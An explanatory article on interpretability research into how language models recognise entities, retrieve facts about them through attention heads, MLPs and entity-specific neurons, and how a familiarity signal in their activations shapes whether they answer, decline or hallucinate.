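# How language models register whether they know an entity, and how this mechanism produces hallucinations

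## What it means for a model to know an entity

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights over a very large body of writing, and users can then retrieve much of the information in that writing by asking questions. Many questions ask for an attribute of an entity, meaning a named thing such as a person, film, city or song. For example, a user might ask for an athlete's sport or a film's director. Models answer many of these questions correctly, but they also hallucinate, producing fluent answers that are false or have no basis in anything the model has learned or read. A hallucination is a confabulation when the model invents an attribute it does not know instead of declining to answer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the computations inside models, have found that a model's internal state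 registers whether a name is familiar, and that this signal affects whether the model answers or declines. Problems arise when the signal does not match what the model actually knows about the entity.

A user might ask a language model when each of three people was born: the basketball player LeBron James, the basketball player Wilson Brown, and an engineer listed as an author of the GPT-5 system card (the safety document that OpenAI published with its GPT-5 model).

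The first answer appears in a huge number of documents, and a capable model gives it easily. Wilson Brown does not exist. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used his name to test Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, and the model declined to answer. Declining is the only correct response, because any date would be made up. The engineer's case is harder because the engineer is real and has a true birth date. But the model's training text may contain little more than the engineer's name in a long list, and may not include the date. The model can decline here too, or it can give a plausible year, which might be right. If the name registers as familiar but the model lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it, the engineer is a half-known entity.

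Whether a model "knows" any of these people depends on which of five things one means.

- Recognising the name: the model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading) mark the name as one met in training. The degree to which they do so is the entity's familiarity.
- Holding a fact: the weights store it in a form that some prompt could bring out.
- Retrieving the fact: the model brings it out for the question actually asked.
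- Giving a true answer: the output matches the world, by whatever route the model got there.
- Deciding to answer: the model commits to an attribute instead of declining. "Decision" implies no deliberation, only that the computation ends one way or the other.

In a knowledge refusal, a model declines to answer because it lacks information, not because the request is harmful. Some models decline by default, so they need a trigger to answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes this default in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

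### Recognition in current models

False recognition also occurs in larger and newer models. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna in late October 2026. The paper is mainly about using models to label texts for social science, but it begins with a recognition test. Wang and Song took the 1,000 most-viewed English Wikipedia articles about people over the preceding year, dropped five whose subjects were not individuals (including a duo and a dynasty), and built up to four control names for each of the remaining 995 people. One control kept the first name, one kept the surname, one differed from the full name by a single edit, and one was an unrelated synthetic name that suited the person's region and gender.

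Each prompt gave the model one name without context and asked whether it knew of a specific real person with exactly that name. The prompt told the model not to guess and included a separate field for a real person with a similar name. The models recognised 93 to 99% of the public figures. Gemini 3.8 Flash also claimed to know a real person behind 19.9% of the synthetic names, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 5.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

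It is less certain how many of those claims are false. Wang and Song discarded a candidate name only if it belonged to someone whose entry in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, had ten or more sitelinks (roughly, articles in ten language editions). A synthetic name may therefore belong to a minor footballer or local politician who appeared in the model's training data, so the percentages are upper bounds on false recognition. Partial matches with famous names do not seem to trigger the claims, because names that shared a celebrity's surname drew fewer claims than unrelated names did (11.0% against 19.9% for Gemini). All three models got the same names and instructions, so the difference between 5% and 20% lies either in how familiar the names register or in how readily each model answers yes, and a questionnaire cannot separate the two.

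Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, measure whether models know an entity by checking what they say about it. They asked 36 models what they knew about each of 4,685 people, tools, papers and other entities, giving a short context (role, affiliation, field) to identify which entity the name referred to. The models could reply "unknown". Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged each response against a reference text. A response earned credit only if it contained a specific true fact about the entity that a model could neither guess nor infer from the context. An entity's score, called NameRank, is the share of the 36 models that earned credit. Fictional people and things tested the same way scored about 0.01.

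Turing, Fields and Nobel laureates score above 0.95, ordinary working researchers 0.40, and gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad 0.12. The engineers listed on the GPT-5 system card score 0.09, or about three models in 36. That figure may be too high, because on a smaller sample Gemini gave them 0.07 and GPT-5.1, a stricter judge, gave them 0.00. Models that finished training after the card appeared in August 2025 earned credit no more often than those that finished before it (0.04 against 0.05). A late training date does not prove that the card was in the training data, but the result fits the idea that a model can be trained on a name and still be able to state almost nothing about the person.

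Li and Shi use "recognition" to mean, in the terms above, the retrieval of a true fact. If a model's activations mark an engineer's name as familiar but the model gives no information about the person, it scores zero on NameRank, the same as for a name that was not in its training data. Some models on the panel never decline and write a confident biography for anyone. Across the panel, models gave about 128,000 responses other than refusals. Roughly a third of these contained nothing the judge could credit, because the biography was either invented or contained only generalities.

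Another result from Li and Shi seems at odds with models claiming to know 14 to 20% of the synthetic names. They showed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs of entities and asked which of the two each model knew more about. In 684 pairs of a fictional entity and one the model knew, the models chose the fictional one once. These were different models, and comparing an entity with a known one is an easier test than answering yes or no about it alone. But Li and Shi had also checked that a web search did not turn up their fictional names, a stricter screen than ten sitelinks, which makes it more likely that some of the "synthetic" people in the other study are real.

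### Where the five notions come apart

It is hard to tell from a model's wrong answer whether the model lacks the fact or holds it but fails to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) separates the two cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. A fact counts as encoded (held) if the model can reproduce it in its original context. The model sees the article up to the missing name, either as a text to complete or with a question at the end, and must get the name right in more than half of its gradable responses to at least one of these two prompts. A fact counts as known only if the model meets the same threshold on each of four ordinary questions, two in the direction of the source text and two reversed.

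By these measures, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 hold 95 to 98% of the facts but fail to recall 25 to 33% of them when they answer immediately. Writing out intermediate reasoning first lets them recover 40 to 65% of the facts they held but could not give directly. Typically, a model can answer a question in one direction but not the other. For example, it can say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but not which famous band played its first gig there. Part of the gap between "encoded" and "known" facts comes from how the terms are defined. A fact counts as "encoded" after a single success, with a hundred words of the original article as a substantial hint, but no longer counts as "known" if the model fails one time in four. The asymmetry between forward and reversed questions does not depend on these criteria.

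Several of the cases below come from a later stage of Wang and Song's study, in which the model reads a short text that names a celebrity but doesn't give their occupation, age or country. The model is told to label only what the text supports. GPT-5.6 Luna labelled Sheryl Crow an entertainer after reading that she likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden.

| Pair | A case where the two part |
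|---|---|
| Recognising, holding | A model claims to know the bearer of a synthetic name that nobody bears, so there is no fact to hold. |
| Recognising, retrieving | A model does know a basketball player but fails on the particular attributes asked, a possibility that Ferrando and colleagues concede for their own labels. |
| Recognising, true answer | Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 98.8% of the public figures, and for about 12% of those it gave a country that disagrees with Wikidata. |
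| Recognising, deciding | Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised nearly all the celebrities, and on the silent texts declined to name an occupation for any of them. |
| Holding, retrieving | The Boardwalk question. |
| Holding, true answer | A model reasons or guesses its way to the right answer from other facts, without having the fact itself encoded (Calderon and colleagues find this uncommon). |
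| Holding, deciding | The models on the NameRank panel that never decline write a biography whether or not they hold anything about the person. |
| Retrieving, true answer | A model brings out genuine facts about a different person of the same name. |
| Retrieving, deciding | On silent texts GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's remembered occupation 17.0% of the time, and 29.3% when the prompt promised a bonus for definite labels. The weights were the same in both cases. |
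| True answer, deciding | Of the 359 definite labels for occupation, age or country that Luna gave on silent texts, 354 were true of the celebrity. The instructions called for declining every time. |

### The parts of a transformer

All of this evidence comes from questions and answers. Looking inside a model takes some vocabulary.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a rare surname may become several tokens. At each token's position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. The stream passes through a stack of layers (42 in the nine-billion-weight version of Gemma 2). Each layer takes the vector as input and adds something to it, so the stream is a running total of the layers' outputs. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position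 into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

Attention heads and MLPs (feed-forward sublayers) both write to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes how much weight to give to that position and every earlier one, then copies over a transformed version of the information there. An MLP works on one position at a time. In a question about a person, the name comes before the position where the model must produce the answer, so only attention heads can carry information about the person from one to the other. Because heads can't draw on later positions, the last token of the name is the first position where the whole name is available. This is why Ferrando and colleagues read the stream there.

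Researchers usually look for a property as a linear direction, a fixed vector *d* such that the stream *x* points further along *d* when the property is present. That properties take this form is a hypothesis, though a productive one. A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions without labels. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite the stream as a sum:

x ≈ Σ a_j d_j + b

Each *d_j* is a direction from a large learned dictionary, *a_j* is how strongly that dictionary entry, called a latent, is active on *x*, and *b* is a constant offset. Training penalises both the squared error of the reconstruction and the number of active latents. The dictionary has many more entries than *x* has numbers, but only a few are active at once, so a single latent often corresponds to something a person can name. Ferrando and colleagues found some latents for Gemma 2 that are active almost only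 on entities the model can recall facts about, and others that are active almost only on entities it cannot.

### Reading a signal and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum, trained on labeled activations, such as those from known and unknown names. Researchers usually grade a probe, or any other score, by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

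Probes and latent activations yield correlations. If a probe separates known from unknown names, the stream at that layer carries something correlated with the difference. That could be familiarity, but it could also be token count, if invented names split into more tokens, or country, if the unknown players in the data come mostly from a few countries. Even a probe that detects familiarity may have found information that the model does not use. *Before the Word* (2026) cites work in which linear probes recover numerical magnitudes from a model's internal states more reliably than the model reports them in its answers.

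To learn what the model uses, researchers change its activations during a run and observe the effect on the output. Steering adds a multiple of a direction d to the residual stream, x_new = x + αd. If steering along a direction makes a model decline to give LeBron James's birth date, that direction can influence declining, but it may not do so in ordinary runs. Because a large enough change in any direction disturbs a model, the experiment also needs random directions of the same length for comparison.

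Ablation removes something instead. Ferrando and colleagues ablated a direction *d* by subtracting the part that lies along *d* from every weight matrix that writes into the residual stream, so that no component could write along it. If a behaviour disappears after an ablation, it depended on what the researcher removed or on something damaged along with it. It is harder to interpret a behaviour that survives, because another component may be compensating for what was removed.

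Activation patching compares two runs, such as one prompt about a known singer and one about an unknown singer. The researcher copies a single activation from the first run into the second and measures how far this restores the first run's answer, where 1 means full recovery. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the difference that affects the answer is located. The method can also show that a model contains information it fails to retrieve. *Before the Word* reviews work by Biran and colleagues on questions that require an unstated intermediate entity. Copying a representation from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the cases the model had got wrong.

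*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports both measuring and manipulating a familiarity signal in Gemma-4-12B. Among well-known athletes, a familiarity score taken from the activations separated questions the model refused from those it answered with an AUROC of 0.955. That result alone could reflect another factor that varies with fame. The researchers also steered the model along the familiarity direction. A strong enough push towards "unfamiliar" made it refuse every question about well-known entities, and with a push the other way it refused none about unknown or fabricated ones. In the Polish-language test, random directions of equal length made the text incoherent but never produced a refusal, so the effect is due to the direction of the push rather than its size.

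## How a model retrieves a fact about an entity

Suppose a model has to predict the next token after "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The correct continuation is "Honolulu". The prompt contains an entity (Barack Obama) and a relation (the words that specify which attribute of the entity to give). Information from both has to reach the final token, "of", where the model produces its answer.

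Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe three steps:

1. Enrichment. At the last token of the name, "Obama", the MLPs in the early layers add attributes of the person to the residual stream. These might include president, Democrat, Hawaii and Honolulu. This position cannot draw on later tokens, so the model retrieves the attributes without any information about the question that follows.
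2. Relation. Attention heads carry information from "was born in the city of" to the final position, where the stream now reflects that the answer should be a birthplace.
3. Extraction. In the upper layers, attention heads at the final position read the enriched vector at "Obama" and copy out the attribute that fits the relation.

Geva and colleagues worked this out in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights. Their standard example is "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple".

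### Tracing facts to the name's last token

A year earlier, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) had noticed the importance of the name's last token in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran the largest GPT-2 model three times on each of 1,000 facts. The first run used a normal prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". In the second run, they added random noise to the vectors for the name's tokens, so the model lost information about which entity the prompt named. In the third, they added the same noise but restored a single activation to its value from the first run. This is activation patching with noise in place of a second entity.

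The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, the residual stream at the name's last token in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about an entity and add them to the residual stream at the name's last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies them to the end of the prompt. They tested this by rewriting the weights of one such MLP, for example so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This is limited evidence about where facts are stored, because Hase and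 others found in 2023 that editing weights outside the places causal tracing identifies can also change a fact. Geva and colleagues cite this mismatch as their reason for studying how models recall facts.

### Blocking the steps one at a time

Causal tracing shows where information is located. Geva and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions to find out where that information moves. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts from a dataset built by Meng's team, all of which the model answered correctly. They set the attention score from the final position to the name's tokens to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero, and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. They blocked attention across a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information blocked at a single layer might get through at the next.

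Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. This difference between layers is the evidence that the relation reaches the final position before the attribute does. Part of the 60% drop is an artefact, because these models do worse whenever they cannot attend to the first token of a prompt, and that token is often part of the name. When the researchers left the first token open, the largest drop was 40%, but the two effects still peaked in different layers. In GPT-2, blocking the last token of the name typically reduced the probability by 50 to 100%, while blocking all the other tokens of the name usually did not reduce it.

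The evidence for enrichment comes from the logit lens, a method that converts the vector at the name's last token into scores for every word in the vocabulary, as if that vector were the model's final output. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's top-scoring words included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Geva and colleagues took the 50 highest-scoring tokens for each entity and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to almost 50%, compared with 4.1% for the average of the name's initial token vectors in GPT-2. When they set the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at the name's last token, the share fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

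For the last step, the researchers used the logit lens to check whether the attention output at the final position ranked the model's answer first. It did so in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the name lowered the GPT-2 figure to 30.2%. When the researchers gave the attention layers an earlier, less enriched version of the name's vector, extraction fell by up to 50%, so this step depends on the first. Attention also did more than pass along the most prominent attribute, since the answers it ranked first had ranked about 1,000th on average in the name's own vector.

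In roughly a third of GPT-2's correct answers, no attention layer ranked the answer first, so the three steps do not explain all recall. The logit lens is also approximate, especially in early layers.

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to explain the enrichment step neuron by neuron, using the narrow task of recalling which sport an athlete plays. They added a stage before enrichment to the account, in which early attention layers gather the tokens of the name at its last token. "Obama" alone could be Barack or Michelle, so the model needs the first name at that position before it can recall facts about the person. They isolated five MLP layers that could recall the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes, but concluded that they had mostly failed to work out how the neurons in those layers did it.

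### How a head copies one attribute

An attribute-extraction head is an attention head that copies an attribute from the entity's last token to the position where the model produces the answer. Four learned matrices determine what it does. Write *x_i* for the residual stream at position *i* and *n* for the final position. The head computes a query from the final position and a key from every position up to it:

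q_n = x_n W_Q,  k_i = x_i W_K

The attention weight on position *i* depends on how well its key matches the query:

A_{n,i} = softmax_i (q_n · k_i / √d_h)

Here *d_h* is the length of the query vector, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then adds this to the stream at the final position:

Σ_i A_{n,i} x_i W_V W_O

In the Obama prompt, the query comes from a position that already carries information about birthplaces. If the key at "Obama" matches this query well, nearly all the attention weight goes to that position, and the head's output is close to *x_Obama W_V W_O*. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. *W_V* compresses the residual stream into a much shorter vector, so one head can pass on only a narrow range of information, such as sports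 or countries. The same matrices can produce a different country for each person because each person's enriched vector is different.

Geva and colleagues found that some heads store facts themselves, in addition to copying what the MLPs supplied. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extraction events and 39.3% of GPT-J's, a head's value and output matrices linked one of the name's tokens directly to the answer. Some of these links require no knowledge of the individual. One head in GPT-2 links "Sven" to Swedish and "Hiro" to Japanese, and another links "van" to Dutch and Amsterdam. Heads like these would presumably also link an invented person named Sven to a nationality.

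### Adding up partial answers

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that the answer usually comes from several weaker contributions, none of which has to be right by itself. This differs from the three-step account, which suggests that the model finds the attribute and copies it. The study used Pythia-2.8b, an open model, and a small handwritten set of facts.

Their method relies on the residual stream being a sum. Apart from a rescaling step, the logit for a token is a linear function of the final stream, so each head's effect on it can be calculated separately. A head's output is in turn a weighted sum over the positions it reads, so they could also divide each head's effect into a part that came from the name and a part that came from the relation. This gave them three types of head:

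- Subject heads ("subject" is their word for the entity) get more than ten times as much of their effect on the right answer from the name as from the relation.
- Relation heads have the opposite ratio. For a question about a capital, they raise the logits of many cities at once, whichever country the prompt names.
- Mixed heads draw on both.

MLPs at the final position behave much like relation heads, raising the scores of a whole class of answers. Under the definition above, only subject heads, and the part of mixed heads that reads the name, extract attributes.

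Subject heads extract facts about a subject whether or not the prompt asks for them. A head that extracts "basketball" from "Michael Jordan" does so even when the prompt asks for his country, but it extracts no sport from "Stephen Hawking". The model can still answer correctly because it adds the outputs of several components, and only the total has to favor the right answer. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by six by starting at −1.5, adding 1 if the number is divisible by two, and adding 1 if it is divisible by three. The total is positive only if the number passes both tests.

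In the Obama prompt, subject heads might raise the scores of Honolulu, Hawaii and Chicago, while relation heads and MLPs raise those of cities in general. Honolulu and Chicago, where Obama built his political career, get both boosts, but Hawaii gets only the first and Paris only the second. If the name's vector boosts Chicago strongly enough, the model will produce a plausible false answer through the same pathway that produces true ones.

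This also suggests how a model could produce a well-formed answer about somebody it knows nothing about. Relation heads raise the scores of cities regardless of the name, so a city could score highest even if the subject heads contribute nothing. This is an inference, because Chughtai and colleagues analysed only prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens. They also report preliminary signs that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject. Later experiments show that the unknown-entity directions Ferrando and colleagues found also affect attribute-extraction heads.

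### Weak enrichment and failed extraction

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for the stage at which retrieval goes wrong. They gave three models about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts, such as "The capital city of France is", and took the highest-scoring capitalised token as the answer, so the models could not decline.

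For each wrong answer, the researchers applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the name's last token. If the true answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they counted enrichment as successful and attributed the error to extraction. Otherwise, they attributed it to enrichment.

| Model | Correct answers | Errors from weak enrichment | Errors from failed extraction |
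|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7 billion weights) | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia (6.9 billion) | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

When enrichment is weak, the entity tends to be obscure and the answer is often nonsensical. When extraction fails, the entity is often more strongly associated with the false answer than with the true one, as in the Chicago case. Yu and colleagues also used a patching experiment to link the first kind of error to lower MLP layers and the second to upper attention layers. The two failures aren't independent, though. Attention had trouble separating the true answer from other attributes in both groups, as one would expect if the true answer had barely reached the name's vector.

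The shares depend heavily on the 1% threshold. For Llama-2, that threshold covers the top 320 tokens, and a common answer such as "English" or "London" might rank that high even if the model hasn't linked it to the entity. The logit lens can also miss a fact that the vector contains in another form. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J may have less knowledge than the other models, but GPT-J answered slightly more prompts correctly than Pythia. The large gap between those two models may partly reflect how well the measure suits each one.

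Another possible sign of error is low attention to the entity. Blocking that attention sharply reduced extraction in GPT-2, so errors should be more likely when a model's heads put little weight on the name without intervention. Yu and colleagues cite work by Yuksekgonul and others that used internal activation patterns to detect hallucinations.

### Single neurons for particular entities

In the three-step account, enrichment builds up gradually over many layers. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* that for many well-known entities, a single MLP neuron in the first few layers gives access to most of this enrichment. They call such neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to only one person.

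To find the cell for an entity, they gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They rescaled each activation to a value *z* that measures how far it lies from the neuron's average on general prompts, and ranked neurons by

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly to the entity's name whatever the prompt asks. For 99% of 200 popular entities, the top-scoring neuron was in layers 0 to 5 of 28. Obama's was neuron 10,941 in layer 2, which also ranked first for most misspellings of his name. For Paris, the same neuron ranked first when the name was written in several different scripts.

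Yona and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these neurons. Multiplying the activation of Obama's neuron by −3 reduced a score for recalling facts about him from 1 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. In the reverse experiment, they replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average entity vector, and activated the neuron for one particular entity. They used 109 questions for which the model ranked the right answer in its top five when the question contained the real name. The answer was in the top five 63.3% of the time with the right neuron active, compared with 1.8% with another entity's neuron or with only the average vector.

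The 63.3% figure is probably too high, because the researchers tried nine activation strengths for each entity and reported the best result. Some cells may also respond to a word more than to an entity. In the published list, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same cell, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers took their readings at the last token.

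The results are much weaker in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, 40 cells passed the suppression test, but only five of those passed the activation test. OLMo-7B did best outside the Qwen family, with 23 out of 37. Yona and colleagues say that coverage is better for popular entities, but this remains untested because all 200 of their entities were popular and they give no breakdown by popularity. If true, it would fit the idea that a half-known entity has no cell of its own.

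*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs matter most in GPT-type models, but finds that factual associations in Qwen models are located more in attention. This is another reason not to generalise from one family of models. The Qwen result seems to conflict with the finding that the clearest entity cells are in Qwen's MLPs. The two are compatible if the cell only identifies the entity and other components supply the facts, which is close to how Yona and colleagues describe it.

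### More than one route to a fact

Even a single model may have several ways to retrieve the same fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that have to process an entity before a model can answer a question about it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 prompts that the model answered correctly.

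Researchers froze the entity's vector at a given layer and used it in all later layers. On average, the earliest layer at which they could do this and still get the answer was about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen. This means that in these models, most individual facts are available early, and the model doesn't need to enrich the vector further to answer the question.

Next they tested which of the early layers were needed. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's vector through some layers and skipped others. They filled the skipped layers with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, so that any information leaking from those layers would favour "English" over "German". The resulting paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, and skipped at least one layer in 33.1% of Llama's cases and 78.6% of Qwen's.

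Extending the search into deeper layers revealed a second working path for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of the prompts, the researchers could join the beginning of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer. This could explain why Hase and others were able to edit a fact at a different place from where tracing had located it. An edit may work by changing a step that the computation needs, even if the model doesn't store the fact there.

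Hochman and colleagues found the alternative paths by interfering with the model, and note that an ordinary run may never use them. There is stronger evidence that several layers contribute to the main path. When the researchers kept only the vector from the end of that path and replaced the activations at all earlier layers with the other entity's, Llama failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.1%. Later positions evidently read from the name at more than one layer.

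They also tried to decode the entity's full name from its vector at each step of the path. This worked for only 12.9% of the main paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen, although the model answered correctly every time. The decoding method could have missed names that were present in another form. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that a model must form an explicit representation of who the entity is before it can look up facts about it.

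### Facts the model holds but does not recall

Calderon and colleagues separated the facts a model holds from those it can recall, and also compared popular facts with rare ones. In the strongest models, the share of facts held differed by only a few percentage points between the two groups, but the share recalled differed by much more, often over 25 points. Making a model larger let it hold more facts but did not necessarily make it better at recalling them.

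Yu and colleagues found that the vectors for obscure entities often contained little of the right information. The model may still have learned that information, because a fact can be in the weights even when the name alone isn't enough to bring it out. Calderon and colleagues' test of whether a model holds a fact supplied many cues besides the name. They studied only the models' answers, so their results can't show whether enrichment or extraction fails when those cues are missing.

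A more specific explanation for the difficulty of reversed questions is that extraction runs from the entity in the prompt to its attribute. Chughtai and colleagues point out that training on "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" can strengthen the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk without creating a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. When Calderon and colleagues let models pick the answer from a list, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. This fits the explanation, because a list that includes Oasis lets the model start from the band and retrieve the club. Reasoning in writing before answering may help for the same reason. Once the model has written "Oasis" as a candidate, its attention heads can read attributes from that name as they would from a name in the question.

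All these facts come from Wikipedia, which developers probably favour in training data. Models may therefore hold a smaller share of the facts about people like the engineers listed on the GPT-5 system card.

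## Directions that mark entities as known or unknown

By the middle layers of a transformer, the vector at the last token of a name already holds many of the entity's attributes. In a paper released in November 2024 and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Ferrando and colleagues searched the same position for a direction that indicates whether the model can recall facts about an entity, across entity types as different as basketball players and songs. They sorted thousands of entities into known and unknown by how well the model answered questions about them, then looked for sparse autoencoder latents that were active on one group and inactive on the other.

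### Sorting entities by the model's answers

The entities and their attributes came from Wikidata.

| Entity type | Number | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | Birthplace, birth date, teams |
| Films | 10,895 | Director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast |
| Cities | 7,904 | Country, population, elevation, coordinates |
| Songs | 8,448 | Artist, album, year, genre |

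For each attribute, the researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and compared the continuation with Wikidata using fuzzy string matching, which accepts small differences in spelling. The model was the base version of Gemma 2, which has not been further trained as a chat assistant.

An entity counts as known if the model gets at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it gets all of them wrong. The researchers discarded entities with exactly one right answer, which probably removed many that were partly known.

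These labels describe the model's knowledge, so a real town can be "unknown", and the same entity can be known to a large model and unknown to a smaller one. The labels are rough, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, because a model can guess correctly. It might infer a city's country from the language of its name, or get a song's genre right by always answering "pop". Requiring two right answers makes a lucky guess less likely to count as knowledge.

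The choice of unknown entities affects what the method can find. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on making models forget chosen entities, uses the same method but with synthetic names such as "Jaime Vasquez" as the unknown entities. A latent could then score well by detecting names that never appeared in training, even if it did not respond to a real person the model knows nothing about. The original labels are better for finding a signal about recall.

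### Scoring the latents

The researchers used 50% of the entities to select latents, 10% for validation and 40% for testing. For each entity, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the name in every layer. They passed these vectors through Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2. In these autoencoders, a latent's activation is exactly zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold, so each latent is either active or inactive on a given token.

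Let f_known be the share of known entities on which a latent is active, and f_unknown its share of unknown ones. Its two separation scores are

s_known = f_known − f_unknown

s_unknown = f_unknown − f_known

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 200 known players and 100 unknown ones. A latent is active on 170 of the known players and 10 of the unknown ones, so its shares are 0.85 and 0.10. Its known score is 0.75 and its unknown score is −0.75. A latent that is active on every name would score zero, as would one that is never active.

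The separation score depends on how often a latent is active, not on how strongly it activates. For a detector that is only on or off, a separation score of s corresponds to an AUROC of (1 + s)/2, so a score of 0.75 gives an AUROC of 0.875.

A high score on players alone might come from a latent for famous athletes. To find latents that work more widely, Ferrando and colleagues calculated the score separately for each entity type and kept only the lowest of the four. They then chose the latent whose lowest score was highest:

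known-entity latent = the latent with the largest min_t s_known(t)

Here *t* runs over players, films, cities and songs. The same rule with s_unknown gives the unknown-entity latent. These invented scores for three latents show how the rule works:

| Latent | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
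| C | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

Latent A has the highest average but barely works on songs, and latent C is useful only for players. The max-min rule selects B because it works on all four types, although it has the top score only on songs. To keep the chosen latents specific to entities, the researchers also excluded any latent that was active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large text collection.

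### What the chosen latents detect

In Gemma 2 2B, the best separation scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 of 26, and then level off. The best max-min score also rises towards the middle layers. Latents in early layers tend to separate known from unknown entities less well and for fewer entity types, while the latents that work across types appear in the middle layers. This fits the account of retrieval in which early layers assemble the name and add attributes at its last token, since a signal about whether the model can recall anything would be easier to compute afterwards.

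The two latents that ranked highest overall come from the plateau after the peak. Che and Li (2026) audited both in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* and report that the known-entity latent is at layer 13 and the unknown-entity latent is at layer 15.

Ferrando and colleagues illustrate the latents with names that differ only slightly:

| Known-entity latent active | Unknown-entity latent active |
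|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Michael Joordan |
| 12 Angry Men | 20 Angry Men |
| Yellow Submarine | Turquoise Submarine |
| San Francisco | Anthon |

"12 Angry Men" and "20 Angry Men" end in the same word, as do the two submarine names, so a latent that distinguishes the names in either pair at the last token must depend on the earlier words. However, these examples are hand-picked, and the "Joordan" result could also reflect the unusual spelling.

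The researchers also tested the latents on sentences written by a language model. Some sentences mentioned real companies, apps, landmarks and scientists, such as L'Oréal and the Mona Lisa, and others mentioned invented things, such as "Quixium alloy". They took the results as a sign that the latents are highly general. This check matters because the selection rule partly ensures that the latents generalize across players, films, cities and songs. A stricter test would choose a latent using three of these entity types and score it on the fourth.

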